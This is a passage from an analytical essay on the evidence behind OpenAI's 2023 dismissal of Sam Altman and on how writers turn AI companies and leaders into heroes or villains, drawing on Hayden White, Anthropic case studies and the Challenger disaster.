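- **Earlier jobs.** Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman once led, had supposedly pushed him out for similar behaviour.

Most of the examples are about management, and they differ in seriousness. In one, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever told the lawyers that the demands seemed unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. If so, this is an example of indecision rather than lying.

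Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots. She was also Sutskever's only source for the Y Combinator story, which she had heard from Lightcap, so it reached the directors third-hand. Sutskever did not check the story with Lightcap or ask Kwon about the safety review, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. The memo named several other people who might have known more, but he said it had not occurred to him to interview them.

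Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of the episode with Pachocki, and he said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of the safety review. The deposition therefore weakened the memo as an investigation but was not a retraction. The outside directors may have done some of the checking themselves. Murati told Farrow and Marantz that the board had asked her for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate.

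Questions from OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, revived the idea of an outside plot. She established that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever then described talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. He said the talks took place on the weekend after the dismissal and ended "extremely briefly" afterwards because of practical obstacles. He also said the other directors were more supportive than he was, and recalled Toner as the most supportive.

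The timing makes the merger talks weak evidence of a plot, since the directors might have been looking for someone to run a company in crisis. Zvi reports in *OpenAI*, a newsletter post about the deposition, that Toner says Sutskever's version of the talks is untrue and that the talks had nothing to do with the rest of the affair. Sutskever was not close to Toner. He had rarely spoken to her in 2023, and in October he had at one point supported removing her from the board over an article in which she praised Anthropic.

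Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he later testified was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties gave him reasons to be gentle with Altman. He stood by the accusation of lying anyway, which makes it more credible as his sincere view but doesn't make up for the interviews he never did.

### The memos in *The New Yorker*

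In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported that they had read Sutskever's memos and Dario Amodei's private notes. They found no single damning act in either. In a summary quoted by Semafor, they described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

The reporters did add evidence on safety procedures. They wrote that at a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users adapt the model to particular tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee told her about the Indian test, which Altman had not mentioned.

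The reporters also quoted Kwon's Slack reply to Murati's question about GPT-4 Turbo. He was "confused where sam got that impression", meaning the idea that the model needed no safety approval. The reply is better evidence than Sutskever's memo because Kwon wrote it at the time and was the person whose opinion Altman had cited. It strongly suggests that Altman misreported Kwon's opinion, but it can't show whether Altman lied, misunderstood an earlier conversation or assumed too much from it. OpenAI told the reporters that the matter was "not a big deal".

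The seventy or so pages that Farrow and Marantz described probably include the memo about Brockman as well as the 52 pages about Altman. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, also takes them to concern both men. The page numbers stamped on the lawyers' copy fit this explanation. Eddy called page 529 "the second page in", so the Altman memo began on page 528 and, at 52 pages, would have ended on page 579. The highest page cited in the published excerpts is 570.

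On this reading, the Brockman memo would be about 18 pages long. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the deposition, because Sutskever's lawyers had not handed over the memo. They said Musk's side had never asked for it.

The new reporting also included two interpretations of Altman's words. On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remembered him saying, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as a refusal to stop lying. Altman did not recall the exchange but suggested he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. Sue Yoon, a former director, explained his conduct differently, saying that he gets caught up in his own sales pitches and believes them. If she is right, he could have made many false statements without knowingly telling many lies.

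### The witnesses of May 2026

Jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched Murati's recorded testimony on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the safety board.

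Murati's testimony answered a question that Sutskever could not. The next day, jurors heard Musk's lawyer Steven Molo ask David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was an opinion about a hypothetical case, and Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption behind it.

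Murati accused Altman of undermining her and of setting executives against each other, but said her issue with him was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos." She said he told people what they wanted to hear and had trouble making big, controversial decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that she had recalled *Musk* creating chaos among executives. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the other reports name Altman, and Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, the year Musk left its board.

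Murati, the witness who had supplied the evidence against Altman, then worked to bring him back. She explained that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she feared it "completely blowing up". Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report, adds that she expected researchers to leave for Google's DeepMind or Musk's xAI. She tried to keep them together by rallying them around OpenAI's largest partners, Microsoft and Salesforce. She had not changed her mind about Altman, and she thought he managed the company in much the same way after he returned.

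Khaleej Times reported that Murati had also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. According to CNA, Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both accounts can be true, since she may have discussed the idea without favouring it, or favoured it until she saw the consequences. She has an obvious interest in being remembered for saving OpenAI rather than for helping to start the crisis. Messages between her and Sutskever from before the vote would be the best evidence of what she wanted.

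Toner's recorded testimony, given under oath, largely repeated her 2024 explanation. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said, as quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and she also cited his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two members of his management team. In her account, the starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in her.

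McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events". She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing about other employees copying his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported the phrase that produced most of the headlines.

The agreement between these witnesses is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Toner named Sutskever's approach as a starting point, and Sutskever had relied on Murati. If Murati misjudged Altman, part of the case against him would be wrong in all their accounts. But Toner had asked for the GPT-4 paperwork herself, and both outside directors had attended Altman's briefings, so they had some evidence of their own.

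On May 11 Sutskever testified in person and confirmed the memo's central accusation. He had signed the letter calling for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His reversal is therefore evidence that he feared for OpenAI's survival, not that he had come to believe Altman had been honest.

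Altman testified the next day. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and said he had not known of some of the specific accusations.

Altman's denial was about his intentions, while the board's original statement was about how open he had been. A chief executive can leave directors badly informed without setting out to deceive them. Altman had told Farrow and Marantz that earlier in his career he was "too much of a conflict avoider". That would explain some of the contradictory assurances, but it doesn't as easily explain why he told the directors that a panel had approved features when it had not. The jury didn't have to decide whether to believe him or his former colleagues, because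 it found that Musk had sued too late.

The table shows the status of the main claims after the trial. "Documented" means a quoted text from the time supports the claim, and "reported" means the claim still depends on journalists' sources.

| Claim | First source | Best later evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman was not consistently candid with the board | Board's statement, November 2023 | Testimony of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley | Sworn but disputed by Altman |
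| A discovery called Q* prompted the dismissal | Reuters, November 2023 | None from the directors who voted | Unsupported |
| Effective altruists or Anthropic engineered it | Altman's allies, November 2023 | Merger talks, which began only after the dismissal | Unsupported |
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner, May 2024 | Testimony of Toner and Zilis | Sworn by two former directors |
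| Altman wrongly told directors that a panel had approved features of GPT-4 | Toner, in general terms, May 2024 | Farrow and Marantz's account of the December 2022 meeting | Reported |
| Altman misstated legal advice about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Sutskever's memo, 2023 | Kwon's message and Murati's testimony | Error documented; intent disputed |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Molo's question to Schizer, May 2026 | Murati's testimony that she made sure of a review | Unsupported |
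| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar conduct | Sutskever's memo, 2023 | Former partners' accounts to Farrow and Marantz | Reported; Altman denies being fired |

### Was it about safety?

People who ask if OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman over safety may want to know whether the directors feared a dangerous model, whether Altman had bypassed safety procedures, or whether they thought he was unfit to control a dangerous technology. The evidence supports a different answer to each question.

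The directors almost certainly did not act because they feared a particular model. None of them has supported the Q* report. Sutskever's memo mentions GPT-4 Turbo because of what Altman allegedly said about its review, and Sutskever did not know whether the review had taken place. OpenAI had announced the model eleven days before the dismissal, and the directors did not withdraw it after Altman had gone. In this sense of safety, Lightcap, Shear and OpenAI's summary of the inquiry were right.

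Safety procedures were part of the case for removing Altman, as Toner said in 2024. A section of Sutskever's memo covered the Deployment Safety Board, and the episodes involving GPT-4 and India had already led McCauley to urge her fellow directors to increase their scrutiny. But the directors used these episodes mainly as evidence that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Murati, who knew the most about GPT-4 Turbo, did not consider safety her main complaint.

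It is harder to say whether the procedural lapses alone would have been enough for the directors to dismiss Altman. They had known about the problems with GPT-4 for most of a year when they dismissed him, but they lacked the votes to remove him until three board members left in 2023. The delay is therefore weak evidence that they did not consider the problems grounds for dismissal.

The case that safety played a part in the removal is much stronger if safety is taken to mean distrust of Altman. Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever told another director in 2023 that Altman should not have "his finger on the button", and that he concluded Altman's behaviour did not create the right environment for building safe AGI. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". For these two directors, at least, Altman's honesty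 mattered partly because of what OpenAI was trying to build.

Zvi argues that Altman's dismissal was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and was about ordinary business issues. He has a point, because if distrust alone makes something a safety complaint, almost any complaint about the head of an AI company is one. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", safe AGI included, so he would presumably have objected to it even at a company that made something harmless. Sympathisers of the AI safety movement also have a reason to prefer Zvi's reading, since it clears the movement of blame for nearly destroying OpenAI.

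One exchange is hard to explain as ordinary business. After Altman's dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's directors owed their first duty to the mission, and Toner evidently thought the company's survival could come second. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he testified that his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

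## How decision-makers become heroes or villains

According to Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner told executives in November 2023 that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. A writer could quote this remark accurately and portray her either as the person in the room who took a nonprofit's duty most seriously or as a fanatic who would wreck a company of about 770 people for an idea.

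### Four plots for the same five days

In *Metahistory* (1973), a study of nineteenth-century historians and philosophers, the American historian Hayden White described how writers turn events into stories. He argued that a historian first puts events in the order they happened, producing a *chronicle*. A chronicle has no real beginning or end, because it starts when the chronicler starts recording. The historian turns it into a *story* by treating one event as the opening, others as developments and another as the resolution. In White's example, a king's death can open one story, close another and be a passing incident in a third. The historian also gives the story a *plot*, by which White meant the kind of story it is, and readers understand much of the story's meaning by recognising its kind.

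White borrowed four plots from the literary critic Northrop Frye, and all four fit Sam Altman's dismissal. In a *romance*, a hero overcomes the world and good defeats evil. Altman's allies told a romance in which plotters expelled a founder and loyal staff brought him back. In a *tragedy*, the protagonist falls, and onlookers learn about limits that nobody can change. The obvious protagonist is Sutskever, who removed Altman for the sake of the company's purpose, reversed himself to save the company, and left it the following May.

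A *comedy* in this sense, funny or not, ends with opponents reconciled and their society healthier for the quarrel. OpenAI presented matters roughly this way in March 2024, when it announced the end of the WilmerHale inquiry and returned Altman to the board alongside three new directors. In a *satire*, people turn out to be captives of forces they thought they controlled. A satirist would write about a board that found it couldn't use its full legal power to dismiss its chief executive.

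White acknowledged that there may be other plots and that a long history can contain stories of several kinds. He thought that historians, because they claim not to tell stories for their own sake, tend to use the most conventional plots. More controversially, he held that the grounds for preferring one plot to another are ultimately aesthetic or moral. *Stories About History* (2002) rejects that view but agrees with him that all history involves interpretation.

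### Plots, lies and bias

A writer can weigh facts fairly, report them truthfully and still arrange them as a triumph or a betrayal. Choosing a plot in this way differs from lying, which means saying what one believes to be untrue. It also differs from bias, since a biased writer may believe every word but weighs the evidence unevenly, for instance by trusting a friend's diary and doubting an opponent's.

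Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the history of Anthropic's scaling policy beside the company's valuations. The promise to pause dangerous development was in place when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion. It was still in place at $183 billion in September 2025, and was dropped at $380 billion in February 2026. The company was worth $965 billion by the time it confirmed in June that it had filed papers for a public share sale. The writer does not claim to know that the money caused the change and says that the sequence "appears on its own".

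But the writer chose which dates to line up. Anthropic's value was rising the whole time, so almost any later decision would coincide with a higher valuation. In the month it gave up the promise, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and in April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A list with those two decisions instead could make Anthropic seem more restrained as its value rose. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would be evidence of what caused the decisions.

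A reader can disprove a lie with a document and counter a bias by applying the same test to both sides. To challenge a writer's choice of plot, the reader has to show what else the story could have included. The three problems overlap in practice, since biased writers tend to choose plots that suit them, and a plot can make a mistake easier to miss. For example, a reporter who already sees OpenAI's history as a betrayal is more likely to report Greg Brockman's conditional sentence about a lie as a confession.

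### Four choices that make a hero

White's account suggests some practical questions to ask about any telling of a contested decision:

1. Where does the story start? A wrong done to someone in the opening scene will seem to justify what that person does later.
2. Whose motives does the writer describe? Writers tend to give heroes reasons and villains interests.
3. Which alternatives does the writer mention? The same choice can look brave next to an easier option and reckless next to a safer one.
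4. Where does the story end? A later success or disaster will colour everything before it.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

In the favourable telling, OpenAI was becoming a commercial company, and a group of its researchers left on principle. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they said they had left to build a "safety-first company from the ground up". The story can end with them ceding control of their new company's board to outside experts who would have only a limited financial stake in its success. In this version, the alternative was to stay at OpenAI and lend their names to work they distrusted.

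A hostile writer can start with the quarrels over power and credit that Keach Hagey and Berber Jin described, and end in May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI. In that account, Dario Amodei is a rival who wanted his own company. Some critics in the AI safety movement start earlier, with his team's work at OpenAI on making the GPT models larger. In their version, he helped to start a race and then founded another company to compete in it. They also mention an alternative that the favourable account leaves out, which is to do safety research without building frontier models.

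Some evidence supports each account. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior jobs, and a personal feud between Amodei and Brockman would not easily explain why the others gave up their positions too. They also accepted limits on their control, which a group interested only in power would have had little reason to do. However, Sutskever testified that Amodei had demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

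Distrust explains more of this evidence than either principle or rivalry does alone. If Amodei would have stayed on condition that he reported directly to the board, as Hagey and Jin say, then he objected to working under Altman and Brockman and did not find OpenAI's policies intolerable in themselves. That fits the confrontation in the conference room in early 2020, although the Amodeis may be the source of that story. The best evidence would be a letter or note from 2020 setting out the founders' conditions for staying, particularly if it mentioned a policy they wanted changed.

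### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Amodei starts the story of the first Claude in 2022, when Anthropic had a finished model and could have released it before ChatGPT. In his account, Anthropic chose not to, and OpenAI then started the race that Anthropic had tried to avoid. He presented the decision as a sacrifice in 2026, when he called it "very commercially expensive". A sceptic would start with a young company that had few customers and little computing power, and would end in March 2023, when it began selling Claude anyway.

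Documents from the time support part of Amodei's version. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, so the company plainly had a working chatbot of some kind. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained Claude the previous spring, had prioritized safety research over releasing it, and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic gave this explanation, which is connected with the race, three years before the podcast. Karen Hao, a critic of the industry, also found that Anthropic had no plan to launch a chatbot in the autumn of 2022.

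But having no plan to launch doesn't mean that Anthropic decided to hold back. Nobody has published minutes or messages from 2022 showing that its leaders considered a release and rejected it for safety reasons. They also could only have learned the size of the sacrifice later, because few people, even at OpenAI, expected ChatGPT to be so popular.

OpenAI also delayed a release in the same months and gets much less credit for it. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent more than half a year testing and adjusting it, and released it on March 14, 2023, the same day that Anthropic announced Claude. Writers rarely tell this as a story of restraint, partly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between and partly because of Microsoft's test in India. Those are fair reasons to judge OpenAI's overall conduct more harshly, but they don't justify treating a delay as evidence of good character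 at Anthropic and ignoring it at OpenAI. Anthropic's caution did last longer. Vox reported that only users Anthropic approved could use the first Claude and that the general public had to wait for Claude 2 in July.

### Refusing the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. On February 26 Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an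 adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

The story is close to a pure romance if it starts at the ultimatum. A company defied the most powerful customer in the world and suffered for it, while its rival took the business. Amodei includes the clash in the list of sacrifices he gave his critic Nathan Calvin in October, and thezvi accepts that those sacrifices were substantial.

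The department's officials told the dispute as a story about arrogance. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Their version starts with soldiers who depend on a tool and centres on whether a contractor or an elected government should decide how they use it. Opponents of military AI have their own hostile version, which begins when Anthropic put Claude on classified networks. They can point out that Amodei did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, since he wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough.

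The refusal is well documented because both sides published their positions that week. Anthropic's loss was real but is harder to measure, because the company lost government work but also gained a great deal of public sympathy. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, a response Amodei couldn't have counted on. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that it had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her ruling concerned the government's motives, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's were pure.

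Any judgment of Amodei's refusal depends most on what agreement he could have reached instead. OpenAI said its agreement contained limits like those Anthropic had wanted. If so, Amodei may have refused a deal he could have improved by negotiating. If the limits only repeated what the law already required, his refusal protected something that OpenAI gave up. To tell which is right, historians would need the full contract and the drafts Anthropic rejected, but so far they have only extracts and each side's description.

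### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* sets out the charges. The signers accused the company of using its reputation for caution to win the trust of investors, employees and the public while it retreated from its commitments, including its promise to pause. They objected to its pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, as well as people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up.

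Anthropic itself supplied good evidence for the charge about self-improvement. Its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports the company's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. The evidence about legislation is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and then told the governor that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which became law. Depending on their view of Anthropic, writers can describe the amendments it requested as sabotage or as ordinary drafting.

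The weakest charge is the suggestion that Anthropic changed its policy secretly. Mint's summary describes Anthropic as "quietly stepping back", but the company had published its new scaling policy, and even Tech Trenches says it did not hide the change. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models that compete with Claude. A retired physicist has no such interest, and in any case, whether the charges are true depends on the documents.

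Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. On November 26 Amodei published a long post denying that he wanted humanity to surrender its free will, but The Straits Times reports that he was responding to an article in Axios. The day before, he had written that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, but didn't say where they should be. American securities rules make companies careful about what they say around a share sale, which may explain some of the company's reticence. In September a spokesperson had defended Anthropic's "strongest safeguards in the industry" against a different critic, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also cited its scaling policy, one of the things the November signers complained about.

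The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's exchange with Calvin a month earlier, which thezvi summarizes. Calvin listed nine items, including a team to design Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing, and the company's report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei listed the company's support for SB 53, strict filtering against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The lists share no items, although both describe the same company over much the same period. Amodei observed that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of his examples. thezvi didn't think any of them was a scheme but suspected that circumstances had forced several of the decisions, which would make them less heroic but no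 worse as decisions.

Proof that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would not settle the argument, because some critics see good intentions as part of what makes the company dangerous. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of frightening people to obtain regulations that would favour his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But he also reported the commentator Liron Shapira's view that the staff are truly worried about AI, and that this makes the company hypocritical because its existence helps everyone else feel that building AI is acceptable. The campaigner Holly Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, calls Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company for a similar reason.

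### How companies use their own past

Business historians have studied how established companies tell their own stories. Michael Rowlinson and John Hassard (1993) examined histories of the chocolate maker Cadbury that traced its enlightened treatment of workers to the founding family's Quaker faith. They found that the firm's labour policies owed a good deal to wider movements of the time, and that the company's historians had added the religious explanation afterwards. Roy Suddaby, William Foster and Chris Quinn Trank (2010) introduced the term *rhetorical history* for how a company uses its past to persuade the people it depends on.

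Michel Anteby and Virág Molnár (2012) showed that much of this work is omission. They read 309 internal bulletins that a French aeronautics firm produced over almost fifty years. The editors, who thought of the firm as thoroughly French, repeatedly left out or played down the foreign engineers who had helped build it. No bulletin had to contain a falsehood, and only someone who read many of them could see the pattern.

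These studies suggest two checks on the histories that AI companies tell. The first, the Cadbury check, is to look for a company's explanation in documents from the time of the decision. Anthropic's account of the first Claude does fairly well, since the company gave its reason within a year. OpenAI's "original staged release plan" for GPT-2 does less well, since it was missing from the first announcement. The second check is to read a company's statements over many years and note what it always leaves out. A reader could check how often Anthropic's accounts of its origins mention that its founders had led the work on GPT-3, or how often OpenAI mentions that its directors once dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive.

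Companies have the most reason to tell such stories when they need something. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that both companies stood to gain from their warnings that autumn, which positioned them as cautious leaders just when they needed capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply better answers the charge about timing, because the company can document that it said the same things before it had shares to sell.

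### Musk and Altman as defenders of the mission

In *Musk v. Altman*, each man claimed to have protected OpenAI's mission from the other, casting himself as the hero and his opponent as the villain.

| | Musk's telling | Altman's telling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2015, when Musk helps to found a charity and funds it | 2017, when Musk demands control of a new company |
| Motives described | The founders' desire for money | Musk's desire for power, and later for an advantage over a competitor |
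| Alternative mentioned | Remaining a nonprofit | Running out of money, or handing OpenAI to Musk |
| End | A business worth hundreds of billions of dollars | A nonprofit with one of the largest endowments in the world |

Each version depends on leaving something out. Musk's is less convincing if it includes his own talks about a for-profit company in 2017, or a February 2018 email, later published by OpenAI, in which he endorsed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. Brockman's note that "the true answer is that we want him out" weakens Altman's version, which also says little about smaller alternatives, such as remaining a research laboratory that did not try to build the largest models. The founders rejected that option because they thought it would leave the future to Google, but this strategic argument does not prove that they had no choice.

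The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which fits a satire better than the romance each man wanted. A verdict for Musk would have cast him as the charity's rescuer, and a verdict for Altman on the merits would have cleared him of betrayal.

### Altman as Oppenheimer

Journalists often compare Altman with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and Altman has encouraged the comparison. In 2019 he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that OpenAI aimed to be as ambitious as the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. When Metz profiled him in 2023, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer's view that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that they share a birthday.

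Oppenheimer's life shows how much a story's genre depends on where the biographer ends it. A biography that stops at the successful test in July 1945 is a romance, while one that continues to 1954, when the government revoked his security clearance, is a tragedy. In December 2022 the US energy secretary annulled that decision because the process had been unfair, and a book that ends there is nearer to comedy in White's sense. Altman's expulsion lasted five days, and his story has no comparable ending yet.

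Comparing Altman to Oppenheimer flatters him even when a critic does it, because it implies that he is building something as momentous as the bomb and is personally responsible for it. The comparison is otherwise a poor fit. Oppenheimer was a scientist working for a government, under an army general, Leslie Groves, and the president decided how to use the result. Altman raises money, manages people and sells a product, which makes him more like Groves, except that he has shareholders. In OpenAI's history, Sutskever is the closer match for Oppenheimer, as the scientist who made the technology work and then became frightened of it.

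Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* disappointed Altman, who wrote in July 2023 that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists. He thought *The Social Network*, a film about the origins of Facebook, had inspired people to start companies. But *The Social Network* portrays Mark Zuckerberg fairly harshly, so writers who choose the plot may still not control how audiences see the hero.

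### What *Artificial* changes

Andrew Garfield, who played Zuckerberg's betrayed partner in *The Social Network*, plays Altman in Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*. The film has screened only at festivals so far, so reviews are the main evidence of its contents. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* reports that Amazon MGM Studios dropped the finished film and NEON took over distribution. The headline makes a villain of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, but the review only calls his motive "easy to assume".

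Critics disagree about what kind of story the film *Artificial* tells. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* treats it as a tragedy about good intentions. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) calls it a comedy-drama with Altman as "a manipulative Bond villain". ScreenAnarchy found Garfield's Altman the most convincing human being in the film and credited the actor more than the script.

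Guadagnino and his screenwriter, Simon Rich, begin their film in 2003, when the young Sutskever walks into the office of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. This makes Sutskever the hero before Altman appears. TheWrap describes the character as a prodigy "incapable of lying" who fails to see what sort of people have recruited him. According to the court record, Sutskever waited until he had the votes to remove Altman, which makes him harder to pity. If the story had started in late 2022, the film would have had to make him a conspirator, justified or not.

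At least one scene seems to rearrange events. The Daily Beast describes a dinner at which Sutskever wins over Altman and Musk by crying "Feel the AGI!" Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that he led staff in that chant at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, seven years after the company's founding. He may have used the phrase earlier, but moving it to the company's beginning gives him a religious fervour that he doesn't show in the founders' early emails.

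According to The Daily Beast's review, the film also shows Musk leaving because OpenAI was making slow progress. Musk did complain in 2018 that OpenAI was falling hopelessly behind Google. But if that is the film's whole explanation, it omits the earlier quarrel over control, which was a large part of what Musk and Altman were fighting about in court.

### People or organisations

Most of these stories explain a decision by the character of the person who made it. Sociologists often look instead at that person's organisation. Their best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, after cold weather affected the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets.

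In the accepted explanation of the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers were the villains. The shuttle programme depended on income from commercial satellites and therefore on frequent launches. When engineers warned against launching in the cold, managers overrode them and broke the agency's rules by not reporting the warning to their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case because she wanted to study an organisation that had violated rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as recalling that, judging by the official report, the people responsible were "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

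Vaughan changed her mind about the Challenger disaster, concluding that it came from "mistake, not misconduct". In addition to interviews, she used more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, assembled by the presidential commission on the accident, to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) reports that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

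Her explanation is a process she calls the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers had not expected any damage to the boosters. When some appeared, they classed it as an increased risk, analysed it, fixed the local cause they found and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Most flights came back without such damage, so each new case looked isolated, and the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted. Their superiors had 60 million parts to worry about and relied on what the engineers told them. Over the years, everyone became used to a fault that would have alarmed them at the start.

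In this account, pressure to launch still matters, but it affected engineers as well as managers and made some options hardly seem available. On the night before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the forecast by telephone. The contractor's engineers set themselves a deadline so that the decision could come before midnight, when costly preparations would begin. They sent charts they had not reviewed as a group. NASA's managers found errors in the charts and attacked the engineers' argument unusually harshly.

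In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) objected that the word "mistake" hides choices and the people who made them. He argued against Vaughan by citing her own book, where she had written that senior officials deliberately weakened the safety system and cut spending on tests. NASA had also picked the booster design that ranked last of four for engineering, and nobody told the astronauts about the engineers' warnings. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' resistance. Allinson thought that managers who followed the rules that night should have broken them.

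Allinson is persuasive about responsibility, since people can be to blame for the rules they write and for obeying them at the wrong moment. He is less persuasive about the claim that Vaughan overturned, because none of this shows that the managers knew they were breaking rules or expected the shuttle to fail. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 also supports Vaughan. Her later essay *System Effects* describes how the official investigators found the same organisational causes behind both accidents, although the physical cause was now falling foam rather than damaged O-rings. The character of the managers in 1986 therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the same organisational failure recurred seventeen years later.

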